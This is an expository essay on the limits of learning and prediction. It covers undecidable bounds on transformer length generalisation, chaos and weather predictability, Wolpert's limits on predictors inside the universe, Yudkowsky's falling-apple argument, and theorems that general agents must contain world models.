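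The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no such method exists. Andy Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and accepts nothing otherwise. They do so in four steps:

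1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs in a string.
3. Write a program for each small equation that accepts only strings with suitable numbers of letters.
4. Join these strings with separators, and require each variable to have the same value wherever it occurs.

Constants and sums are easy, since a program can directly check that the x's and y's together are as numerous as the z's. Products require a trick, because C-RASP has no multiplication and every count starts at the beginning of the string. The solution is to write the product as repeated blocks, with every second block in marked copies of the letters, here capitals. The string for 2 · 3 = 6 is

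xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

which contains two x's, three y's and six z's. At each y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that z's and Z's are equally numerous. Together with a check on the order of the letters, this forces every block to have the same length as the opening run of x's, so the number of z's must be the product.

A method for deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts any string would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such method exists. Equivalence is also undecidable, because a method for deciding it could detect programs that accept nothing by comparing them with one that always answers "no". By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, no computable function therefore bounds the length complexity from above for all program sizes, although the length complexity is finite for each size.

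Ordering the data by something other than length wouldn't help. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* shows that if equivalence is undecidable, there is no computable bound for any ordering of cases that a computer can list, and that a bound for one ordering may imply nothing about another. Given any three different yes-or-no rules over infinitely many strings, at least two agree on each string, so some pair must agree on infinitely many strings. No amount of training data drawn from those strings can separate that pair. For example, a billion strings of brackets nested at most four deep, some of them very long, can't show whether the depth limit is 4, 5 or 6. A model that generalises from short strings to long ones may therefore fail when the test strings are more deeply nested.

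### The bound at fixed precision

Computers also round numbers inside attention. A transformer that does so can count only up to some threshold, and corresponds to a weaker version of C-RASP without subtraction. For these transformers, Andy Yang and colleagues show that a computable bound exists again. With p bits of precision, L layers and d numbers to represent each position, the length complexity is at most on the order of

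2^poly(p, d, L),

where poly stands for some polynomial.

Any bound must grow at least exponentially. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise the strings that contain at least 2^p a's. For p = 20, this rule gives the same answer as "always no" on every string of up to 1,048,575 symbols. Writing down the number 2^20 takes only about 20 bits, so a short rule can refer to something that happens only in very long strings. Similarly, bracket rules with limits of 1,000 and 1,001 need only 10 bits each for their limits, but the shortest string that separates them has 2,002 symbols.

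Ideal training data contain every string up to the length bound, and because that bound is already exponential, the number of strings is doubly exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the number of examples needed to one exponential in the size of the smallest program for the rule, and proves that this is the best possible. It also shows that the necessary strings shrink to polynomial length if repetitions are written as powers, so that a million a's become a^1,000,000, but transformers do not ordinarily receive their input in that form.

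### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems concern exact learning of every rule up to a given size. The training length must therefore be enough to separate the hardest pair of rules, which may be much harder to separate than the rules anybody wants to learn. For example, some one-layer programs compare the number of a's with a fixed fraction of the string's length, as in the rule "more a's than b's". Chen and colleagues prove that a training length proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program is enough for these. The lower bounds also don't rule out learners that are right on nearly all long strings but wrong on a few.

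For many rules, researchers can predict whether transformers will generalise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to substantially longer strings for languages that have one, but for other languages their accuracy collapsed soon after strings exceeded the training length. The procedure requires a description of the true rule, which a learner doesn't have, but developers can use it to identify tasks on which a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs.

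Andy Yang and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers, and none could add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60 digits, and beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference. In later experiments with formal languages, transformers have generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but accuracy has always fallen at great enough lengths. Yang and colleagues suggest that their bounds explain part of this, since a learner may need impractically long strings to find the exact rule. That is possible, but their theorems prove that such long strings are needed only for the worst rules, and addition may not be one of them. The networks were large enough to express the correct rules for the formal languages, so how training adjusts the parameters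 could also be responsible.

### Writing out every step

Another approach is to train models on the intermediate steps of a calculation as well as its result. *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (Xiao and Liu, 2023) proves that this allows generalisation to any length under three conditions. Each step must have a finite number of possible inputs, the model must solve the problem by applying steps repeatedly, and the symbols needed for the next step must always lie within a fixed distance of one another. Adding two digits and a carry meets the first condition, with 200 possible inputs. The usual way of writing a sum breaks the third, because the digits to add lie further apart as the numbers get longer. Interleaving the two numbers' digits would keep each pair together.

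The result assumes that the training data include every possible input of a single step. A learner that stores all 200 cases in a table would satisfy it. Its apparent extrapolation from short sums to long ones is then repetition of steps it has already seen, provided it can also find the right inputs for each step. But a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a 1,000-step calculation without error only about 37% of the time.

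Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, tested a method of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They wrote a program for each of 18 tasks and had it print its execution as a series of small steps, each beginning by repeating the data it would use. After training on 100,000 short examples, the model got 97.0% of short additions right, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. Two earlier ways of formatting addition problems reached only 24.0% and 35.0% on the long ones. In a representative selection of tasks, the model could handle sequences 5 to 10 times longer than those in training. On a task with a greedy algorithm, one that always takes the best immediate option, accuracy fell from 91.8% on medium examples to 62% on long ones, and to 30.8% on long ones when the steps didn't repeat the data. The model had therefore learned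 something that extends well beyond its training lengths, but it didn't execute the algorithm exactly.

Training a model to write out every step does not always teach it to handle longer problems. *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) trained transformers of about 154 million parameters to write out the execution of simple programs, in which every step was trivial. The models did well in distribution but failed systematically on longer programs and on executions with more steps. Unfamiliar positions in the text could not explain the failures, because the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences. Some changes to the network's design helped considerably. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained models on complete solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Success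 depended much more on the structure of the puzzle than on the size of the model.

In their experiments, Hua and colleagues supplied the algorithm, so the model had to learn to follow a procedure rather than discover one from examples of its results. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) tries to avoid retraining the model for each algorithm. It trains a transformer on the execution of random programs in a small language called MicroPy. The aim is for the model to learn the rules of the language itself and apply them to any program in its prompt, though someone still has to write that program. The model keeps only the information it needs for the next step, so its working text doesn't grow with the length of the calculation.

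## Physical limits on prediction since the 1960s

A learner that has found the exact rule for a physical system may still be unable to predict it, because measurements of the system's present state always contain some error. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied simple equations for fluid convection and found that slightly different starting states could develop into considerably different ones. In such systems, called chaotic, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal range of variation.

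Suppose that errors double every two days. An initial error of one thousandth of the full range doubles ten times in 20 days, and since 2^10 is 1,024, it then fills the range. From that point the forecast is no better than a state picked at random from past records. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would reduce the initial error to one millionth, which takes about 40 days to fill the range, so all that extra accuracy buys only 20 more days. In general, if the initial error is a fraction ε of the range, the forecast lasts for

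2 · log₂(1/ε) days.

A 100-day forecast would need measurements accurate to about one part in 10^15.

This limit also applies to Solomonoff's predictor. It makes at most N errors if an N-bit program generates the whole sequence, but for a chaotic system that program must contain the starting state. If the digits of the starting state go on forever without a pattern, no finite program can generate exact readings forever, and the predictor needs about one more binary digit of the starting state for every two days of forecast.

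### Lorenz's limit for the weather

In this example, a sufficiently accurate measurement would still allow a forecast of any length. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that forecasts of some fluids fail after a fixed time, however small the initial error. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that his 1963 equations could not show this effect because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy grows quickly and then spreads to larger and larger eddies.

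Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies of 50 km to eddies of 100 km, and that halving the eddy sizes multiplies this time by 0.63, a typical ratio for three-dimensional turbulence. If we observe everything down to 50 km, errors reach the 100 km scale after one day. Observing down to 25 km extends this to 1.63 days, and observing down to 12.5 km extends it to about 2.03 days. Each further halving adds less, and the total never exceeds about 2.7 days. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, makes the same point about weather models. Refining the resolution from 10 km to 5 km gains only a little forecast time, and each later halving gains less.

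The limit on prediction depends on how much energy the small eddies have. If they have so little that they change no faster than the large ones, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by as much as the one before, and there is no limit. Lorenz estimated the limit with a simplified model of two-dimensional flow, similar in size and total energy to the Earth's atmosphere. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, those the size of a weather system for a few days, and the largest for a few weeks. Later accounts usually give his limit for the weather as about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who had found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere.

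More realistic models have since given slightly longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) say it is an open mathematical question whether the full equations of fluid motion imply any such limit. They find evidence of the effect in simulations and operational forecasts, but only intermittently. Small eddies may also matter less than Lorenz's argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, and concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts.

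### Testing the limit with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. They started each forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. Then they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, and adjusted those numbers to reduce it. After they had repeated this many times, GraphCast's forecasts from the adjusted starting state matched the real weather much more closely.

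They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. The average error after ten days fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of these times, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to fit the following 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until day 27.5, and they were measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

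The method requires the weather it is predicting as an input, so none of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim call the result an existence proof that there are starting states from which a forecast can stay accurate for about a month. But an adjusted starting state can also compensate for mistakes in GraphCast. To check this, they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. The adjusted states reduced its error after four days by an average of 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the difference could come from converting the data, since Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and fewer variables, but much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

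In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) made a small change to GraphCast's parameters for each of 36 starting times, leaving the starting state alone. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A good fit in hindsight therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They also tested changes to the starting state that were accepted only if they improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by only 31%, but they reduced Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14% without this condition.

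Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction of the starting state ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means matching accidental details of particular data. It is easy to do with a chaotic model, because tiny changes to the starting state can lead to almost any later forecast. Their results weaken the case for a firm two-week limit but don't establish a longer one, and nobody yet knows how to find the corrected starting states before the weather happens.

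### Predictors inside the world they predict

Chaos limits prediction only when the present state is not known exactly. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived limits that would apply even to a predictor that knew the state exactly, because the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. His results hold for any laws of physics.

Wolpert describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers by its setup, which includes the question it must answer, and its yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup makes it correctly answer whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup. No device can infer everything in this sense. For example, if we ask a computer whether its answer to this very question will be "no", either answer is wrong.

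The problem also arises when two devices predict only each other's answers. Suppose computer A has to say whether B will answer "yes", and B has to say whether A will answer "no". If their answers match, only A is right, and if they differ, only B is right. More data or faster processors would not change this. So two devices cannot both be able to infer each other's answers if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

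Wolpert also defines a strong inference device, his counterpart to a universal computer, which can be set up to work out what other devices would conclude. He proves that no universe can contain more than one. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) extends the comparison with computers by allowing an inference device to fail to reach a conclusion for some setups, just as a program may run for ever on some inputs.

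These results use a definition of inference that requires perfect reliability. A device that made one mistake in a billion would not meet it, though it would be good enough for almost any purpose. Wolpert also gives a version for probabilistic devices. The contradictions arise only when what is being predicted depends on the predictor's answer, as with Putnam's opposing sequences. A computer's prediction of an eclipse has no effect on the Moon, so Wolpert's argument doesn't rule out predicting eclipses perfectly. The argument matters more for agents that have to predict one another, since it shows that they can't all always succeed.

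### A particle that computes

Some physical systems would be unpredictable even to an observer outside the universe who knew their exact starting state. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed that a single particle moving in a three-dimensional force field can act as a Turing machine. Almost any question about the particle's long-run motion is then undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every starting position.

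A particle's position can store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of two coordinates. Suppose the tape uses the symbols 0 to 9, and the machine is reading a 3 followed by 1, 4 and so on, with 2 and then 7 to its left. The coordinates are then x = 0.314… and y = 0.27…. When the machine moves one square to the right, the 3 passes from x to y, giving x = 0.14… and y = 0.327…. This step stretches space tenfold in the x direction and squeezes it tenfold in the y direction. Changing a symbol moves the particle by an amount that depends only on the digits nearest the decimal point. Determining whether the particle will ever enter a certain region can then be equivalent to determining whether the machine will ever halt.

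This requires a position with infinitely many exact digits, no outside disturbance and unlimited time. In a box a metre wide, the tenth digit already corresponds to the width of an atom. A real particle could therefore store only about ten symbols in each coordinate, and we could in principle always determine whether a machine with so little memory halts. Even for the ideal particle, we can find its position after any given number of steps by simulating them, and only questions about whether something will ever happen are undecidable.

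Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, found a similar result for materials. The spectral gap is the difference between a quantum system's lowest and next-lowest energies, and it determines much of the system's behaviour at low temperatures. They encoded the halting problem in the forces between particles, so whether the material has a gap depends on whether a program halts. The idealisation here is an infinitely large material. One could in principle calculate the gap for any finite piece, but there is no general rule for how large a piece must be before its gap can be used to predict what happens at larger sizes. Bounds on training length for transformers involve much the same difficulty.

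In Quanta Magazine (2025), Wolpert describes the limits set by undecidable systems as "inviolable". This is true of ideal systems, since no program can ever solve the halting problem. But real systems are finite and noisy, so when they are unpredictable, the cause is more likely to be measurement error or the time a calculation would take.

### Three frames of a falling apple

If measurements limit how far ahead a learner can predict, they might also limit what it can work out about the laws of nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would need surprisingly few measurements to work out those laws. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity receives a message at one bit per second. After about five hours, people notice that it is approximately repeating. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that each group resembles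 both the next one and the one 512 places later. This suggests, though nobody has told them so, that the message is a picture with 512 dots in each row.

Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's mechanics. He reasoned that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms. A million-pixel video frame at 24 bits per pixel contains 24 million bits, while a compact statement of general relativity might take only a few thousand.

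In 2023 the blogger titotal replied that the camera's resolution is too low, that the video leaves out variables the theory needs, and that simpler theories fit the same frames.

A webcam's resolution limits what footage of a falling apple can show about gravity. A typical pixel covers about a millimetre of the scene. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, which changes its position in the third frame by about 0.03 nanometres compared with constant acceleration. This is less than the width of an atom. General relativity's corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are about one part in a billion, which would also move the apple by less than an atom's width.

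The frames also leave out variables that a better camera pointed at the same apple would not capture. Newton's law of gravitation involves the masses of both bodies and the distance between their centres, but the frames show one apple at practically one distance from the centre of the Earth, which is mostly out of view. They don't show whether a heavier object would fall at the same rate, a fact central to Einstein's reasoning.

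The simplest rival to general relativity is the theory that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. This theory always fits three frames, because a path with constant acceleration can pass through any three heights. If a program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer, Solomonoff's method initially gives it 2^1000 (about 10^301) times less weight.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that he had claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the theory as a hypothesis, not that it would believe it. Some added that a frame shows much more than an apple's position. Light, shadows and materials all follow physical laws, and a careful reasoner might find evidence in them that people would miss. Before astronomers learned to analyse sunlight, for example, finding out what the Sun is made of might have seemed to require going there. Others argued that the laws of physics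 are so closely related that knowing some of them makes others easy to find. Physicists can derive general relativity, as the description of weak gravity, by assuming quantum field theory and a massless spin-2 particle.

The last answer explains how a theory could be complicated by itself but simple to add to what a learner already knows. But the learner would first need evidence for quantum theory and special relativity, and three webcam frames probably don't contain enough. If its designers supplied these theories instead, most of what it knew about gravity would come from them and not from the apple. Most of the bits in a frame describe things like the colour of the wall and would be equally likely under either theory of gravity, so the number of bits doesn't show whether the frames contain enough evidence.

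Much of the dispute disappears once we separate having a hypothesis from having evidence for it. Solomonoff's predictor already includes every computable theory before it sees the first frame, so general relativity, in any form that a computer can simulate, is under consideration from the start. How far the frames support one theory over another depends on how probable they are under each:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under theory 1 / probability of the data under theory 2).

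If two theories predict the same pixels, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose the camera could locate the apple to within 0.1 mm, with independent random errors. Each drop would then provide, on average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of evidence for the inverse-square law over constant acceleration, so it would take about 20 trillion drops to double the odds.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore believable as he worded it, at least for an ideal reasoner, but no one could learn general relativity from three frames. Having the hypothesis early would still help, because the learner would know what to measure next. A few well-chosen photographs of stars are better evidence about general relativity than any practical number of photographs of apples. The theory predicts that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a simple Newtonian calculation suggests, and astronomers tested this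 during an eclipse in 1919.

### Forecasting a trajectory and learning a law

Chaos limits forecasts of a system's path far more than it limits learning the law that the path follows. For example, under the rule that replaces each value x with 4x(1 − x), two starting values that differ by 0.001 soon lead to quite different paths.

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
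| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The law is much easier to learn. If a learner knows the form of the rule and sees 0.300 followed by 0.840, it can calculate k as 0.840 / (0.300 · 0.700) = 4. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.001, k must still lie between about 3.98 and 4.02, and more readings will narrow that range. Chaos helps because the path visits the whole range of values and so shows how the rule acts on all of them, while a system that had settled to a single value would show only how the rule acts on that value.

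*Indistinguishable States I* (Judd and Smith, 2001) shows that even with a perfect model and an infinite record of past observations, errors in the observations leave a set of possible present states that cannot be told apart. The best possible forecast then gives a probability for each of them. The model can still be used to predict long-run statistics. In the logistic map with k = 4, for example, the value will be below 0.1 about 20% of the time in the long run, for almost any starting value. Lorenz (1975) similarly distinguished predicting how the climate will vary over time from predicting how its long-run statistics depend on the conditions that produce them. The second kind of prediction doesn't require knowing today's weather.

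Some laws are hard to learn because a small error in a constant can change the behavior they predict. In the logistic map, where each value x is followed by kx(1 − x), the values vary chaotically when k = 3.82 but settle into a repeating cycle of three when k = 3.83. Coarse measurements can also hide a law completely. If we set k = 4, draw the starting value from the map's long-run distribution, and record only whether each value is above or below one half, the results have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. *Are deterministic descriptions and indeterministic descriptions observationally equivalent?* proves that many deterministic systems have a random counterpart that gives the same predictions, so observations alone can't always show whether a law involves chance.

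Weather forecasting shows how much a learner can gain by looking for a rule instead of a matching case. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would look for a past state of the whole atmosphere that resembled today's and copy what happened next. Neural networks now forecast as well as physics-based models after training on about 40 years of data, because they learn how one state changes into the next.

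Networks that forecast well may still learn a rule that differs from the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on an artificial system of eight slow variables interacting with 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but errors in their forecasts grew about eight times too slowly. Networks that saw all the variables at every step reproduced the true growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers also compared the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the hourly version for only 2.0 days, although the hourly version's errors grew more as they do in physical models. Some of the hourly version's disadvantage could come from accumulated mistakes, since it takes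 24 times as many steps.

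## Whether a general agent must model its world, from 1970 to 2026

A network can forecast the weather well for days with a rule that differs from the one the weather actually follows. An agent that must choose actions might need a more faithful model, or none at all. Here, a world model is anything in an agent from which one can predict the results of its actions. Other writers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that it covers learned simulators and video generators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model. If a model can be that partial, nearly every competent agent has one. The disagreement is about how much an agent must be able to predict, and how accurately.

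### Regulators and robots

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby considered a regulator that observes the state of a system and responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator keeps the outcomes as predictable as possible. If its responses to one state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system.

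The proof establishes less than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the function can be constant. If a closed hatch keeps a ship's hold dry in all weather, the best regulator always keeps it closed, and its "model" of the weather has the same entry for sunshine and storms. Even a thermostat, which responds differently to different temperatures, cannot predict the temperature an hour from now.

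In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model. He held that the world is its own best model, because an agent with sensors can look at it whenever it needs to know something. He built robots out of layers of simple reactions. In one, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places, all without a central map. Richens and colleagues write that later work has largely supported Brooks, since networks without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. But they also cite growing evidence that such networks learn implicit models, and that some may even plan.

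### What either-or goals reveal

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. The world in their theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but it assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

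A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of depth up to n, an agent with failure rate d must have a probability of success at least (1 − d) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

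The proof uses goals with two alternatives to work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door has a faulty latch, and a push opens it with probability P. We ask a robot either to press the red button and then have the door open on at most three of ten pushes, or to press the green button and then have it open on more than three. The goal has no deadline, so the robot can always return to the closed door and push again, and its chance of success depends only on P and on which button it pressed.

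If P is 0.3, the probability that the door will open at most three times is 65%, so red is the better choice. If we replace "three" with "two" in both alternatives, the probability for red falls to 38%, and green is the better choice. Anyone who saw an ideal robot switch at this point could conclude that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36, without ever seeing the door. A robot with d = 0.1 can press the wrong button only if both alternatives have between about a 47% and a 53% chance of success, so its choices are nearly as informative. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete table of transition probabilities.

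With m tries, the depth is 2m + 1: one sub-goal for the button, and two for each try. A larger m narrows the range of possible values. The theorem states that one can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

| P | d | Largest error at n = 51 | Largest error at n = 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
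| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain a fairly good model if it keeps to that rate on goals with hundreds of sub-goals. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, such as a fire, the error bound at n = 51 is larger than the probability. A depth of 51 allows 25 tries, and the event has a 78% chance of not happening in any of them. An agent that treated the event as impossible would therefore make the best choice in every either-or goal of this kind, and could meet the theorem's standard at n = 51. It would first choose wrongly at 69 tries, when the event becomes more likely than not to happen at least once.

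The conflict with Brooks is smaller than it looks. His argument works best when a robot can easily check the world and undo its mistakes. In the either-or goals, the robot commits itself with its first action, before it has tried the door, so looking comes too late. Richens and colleagues also claim only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or stores it in a separate part. A robot made entirely of reactions could satisfy the theorem if those reactions included the right choice for every goal. The theorem does rule out a shortcut in learning, because whoever trains such a robot still has to get all the information in a world model into it.

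The recovered model is a table of what follows what, which is not the same as a theory. For instance, a network can predict planetary orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

### Immediate goals and small worlds

An agent that only pursues immediate goals doesn't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that if the agent must reach every goal with its next action, an observer can't infer the size of any transition probability from its choices, even if they are perfect. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If all its actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so the observer can't tell whether a given result happens always, never or half the time.

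Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then questioned it about either-or goals and compared the resulting estimates with the true probabilities. For agents with 10,000 steps, raising the maximum goal depth from 10 to 100 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, deeper goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents, but the method still recovered most of the table.

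This evidence is limited because the tested agents were model-based. Each one built a table of transition probabilities from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that when an agent has a model, one can recover that model, including its mistakes, from the agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

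*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between the red and green buttons would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet one could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below one half, the agent must at least favour the better button when the difference is large, so one can still estimate P from how often it presses each button. The guarantee is looser than for agents that don't randomise. For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and n = 51, the largest possible error is about 0.19 rather than 0.105.

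Cifuentes also found much simpler goals that work for agents that don't randomise. The original proof uses alternatives such as "at most three successes in ten tries", which cover a huge number of possible sequences. His goals have only two sequences each, such as "one success" or "three failures in a row". For the door with P = 0.3, one success has a probability of 0.30, three failures 0.34 and four failures 0.24. A perfect agent would choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. These two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent can thus reveal its world model by being good at a fairly small set of simple goals, which makes the assumption of generality easier to meet.

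His other extension covers worlds in which the agent can't fully see what state it is in. The result holds even if all states look the same and the agent can never tell where it is, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times, and for these goals nothing works better. Only the first choice, between red and green, takes skill, and it again depends on P. The agent could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long, he adds, might make the result false too. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem so far about what an agent with limited senses must know to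 reach goals that it can recognise.

### Knowledge of causes

These results concern new goals in an unchanging world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt studied agents whose goal stays the same while the world changes. They proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended this result to problems in which a series of decisions affects the world.

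Adapting to a changed world requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one. For example, suppose smoke appears in a building and an alarm sounds at the same time step. A table of transition probabilities includes how often the two occur together, and an agent could use it to plan perfectly for any goal as long as the building stays the same. But the table would be the same whether smoke sets off alarms or alarms produce smoke. If someone disconnects the alarm, only an agent that knows which one causes the other can predict that the amount of smoke won't change. A complete model of one world, in the sense of the 2025 theorem, can therefore fail out of distribution.

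### What a model may leave out

Most facts about the world make no difference to most goals. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm and colleagues made this precise. They start with a set of policies, which are ways of behaving, and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. Two models are value-equivalent if, for every policy and every function in these sets, they give the same expected value of

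r + γ · v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a courier company sends each parcel to one of two depots with equal probability, and the depots are equally far from the customer. For an agent that wants the parcel delivered, both depots have the same value, say 5. A model in which every parcel goes to the first depot therefore gives the correct expected value. If the agent has to collect the parcel itself, the depots might be worth 4 and 6. The true expected value is still 5, but the simplified model gives 4. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models give the correct expected value for every combination, and with all possible policies and functions only the true model does.

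This explains why Richens and colleagues can extract a complete table of probabilities from their agents. The agents' goals include some for every combination of state, action and result, so every detail is relevant. A person or robot whose goals concern only deliveries could be very capable with a much smaller model. How complete a general agent's model must be depends on how general the agent is and whether its goals depend on every distinction.

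Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about memory. They consider an agent that is in one of several possible worlds and isn't told which. They prove that if two worlds require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories in each. Otherwise it would act the same way in both worlds and be wrong in at least one. Worlds in which the same actions are best for every relevant goal can remain indistinguishable to the agent, however much they differ in other ways. Recovering the transition probabilities as well requires a further assumption, that the agent's memory contains enough to evaluate a set of extra goals that test its predictions of the next step.

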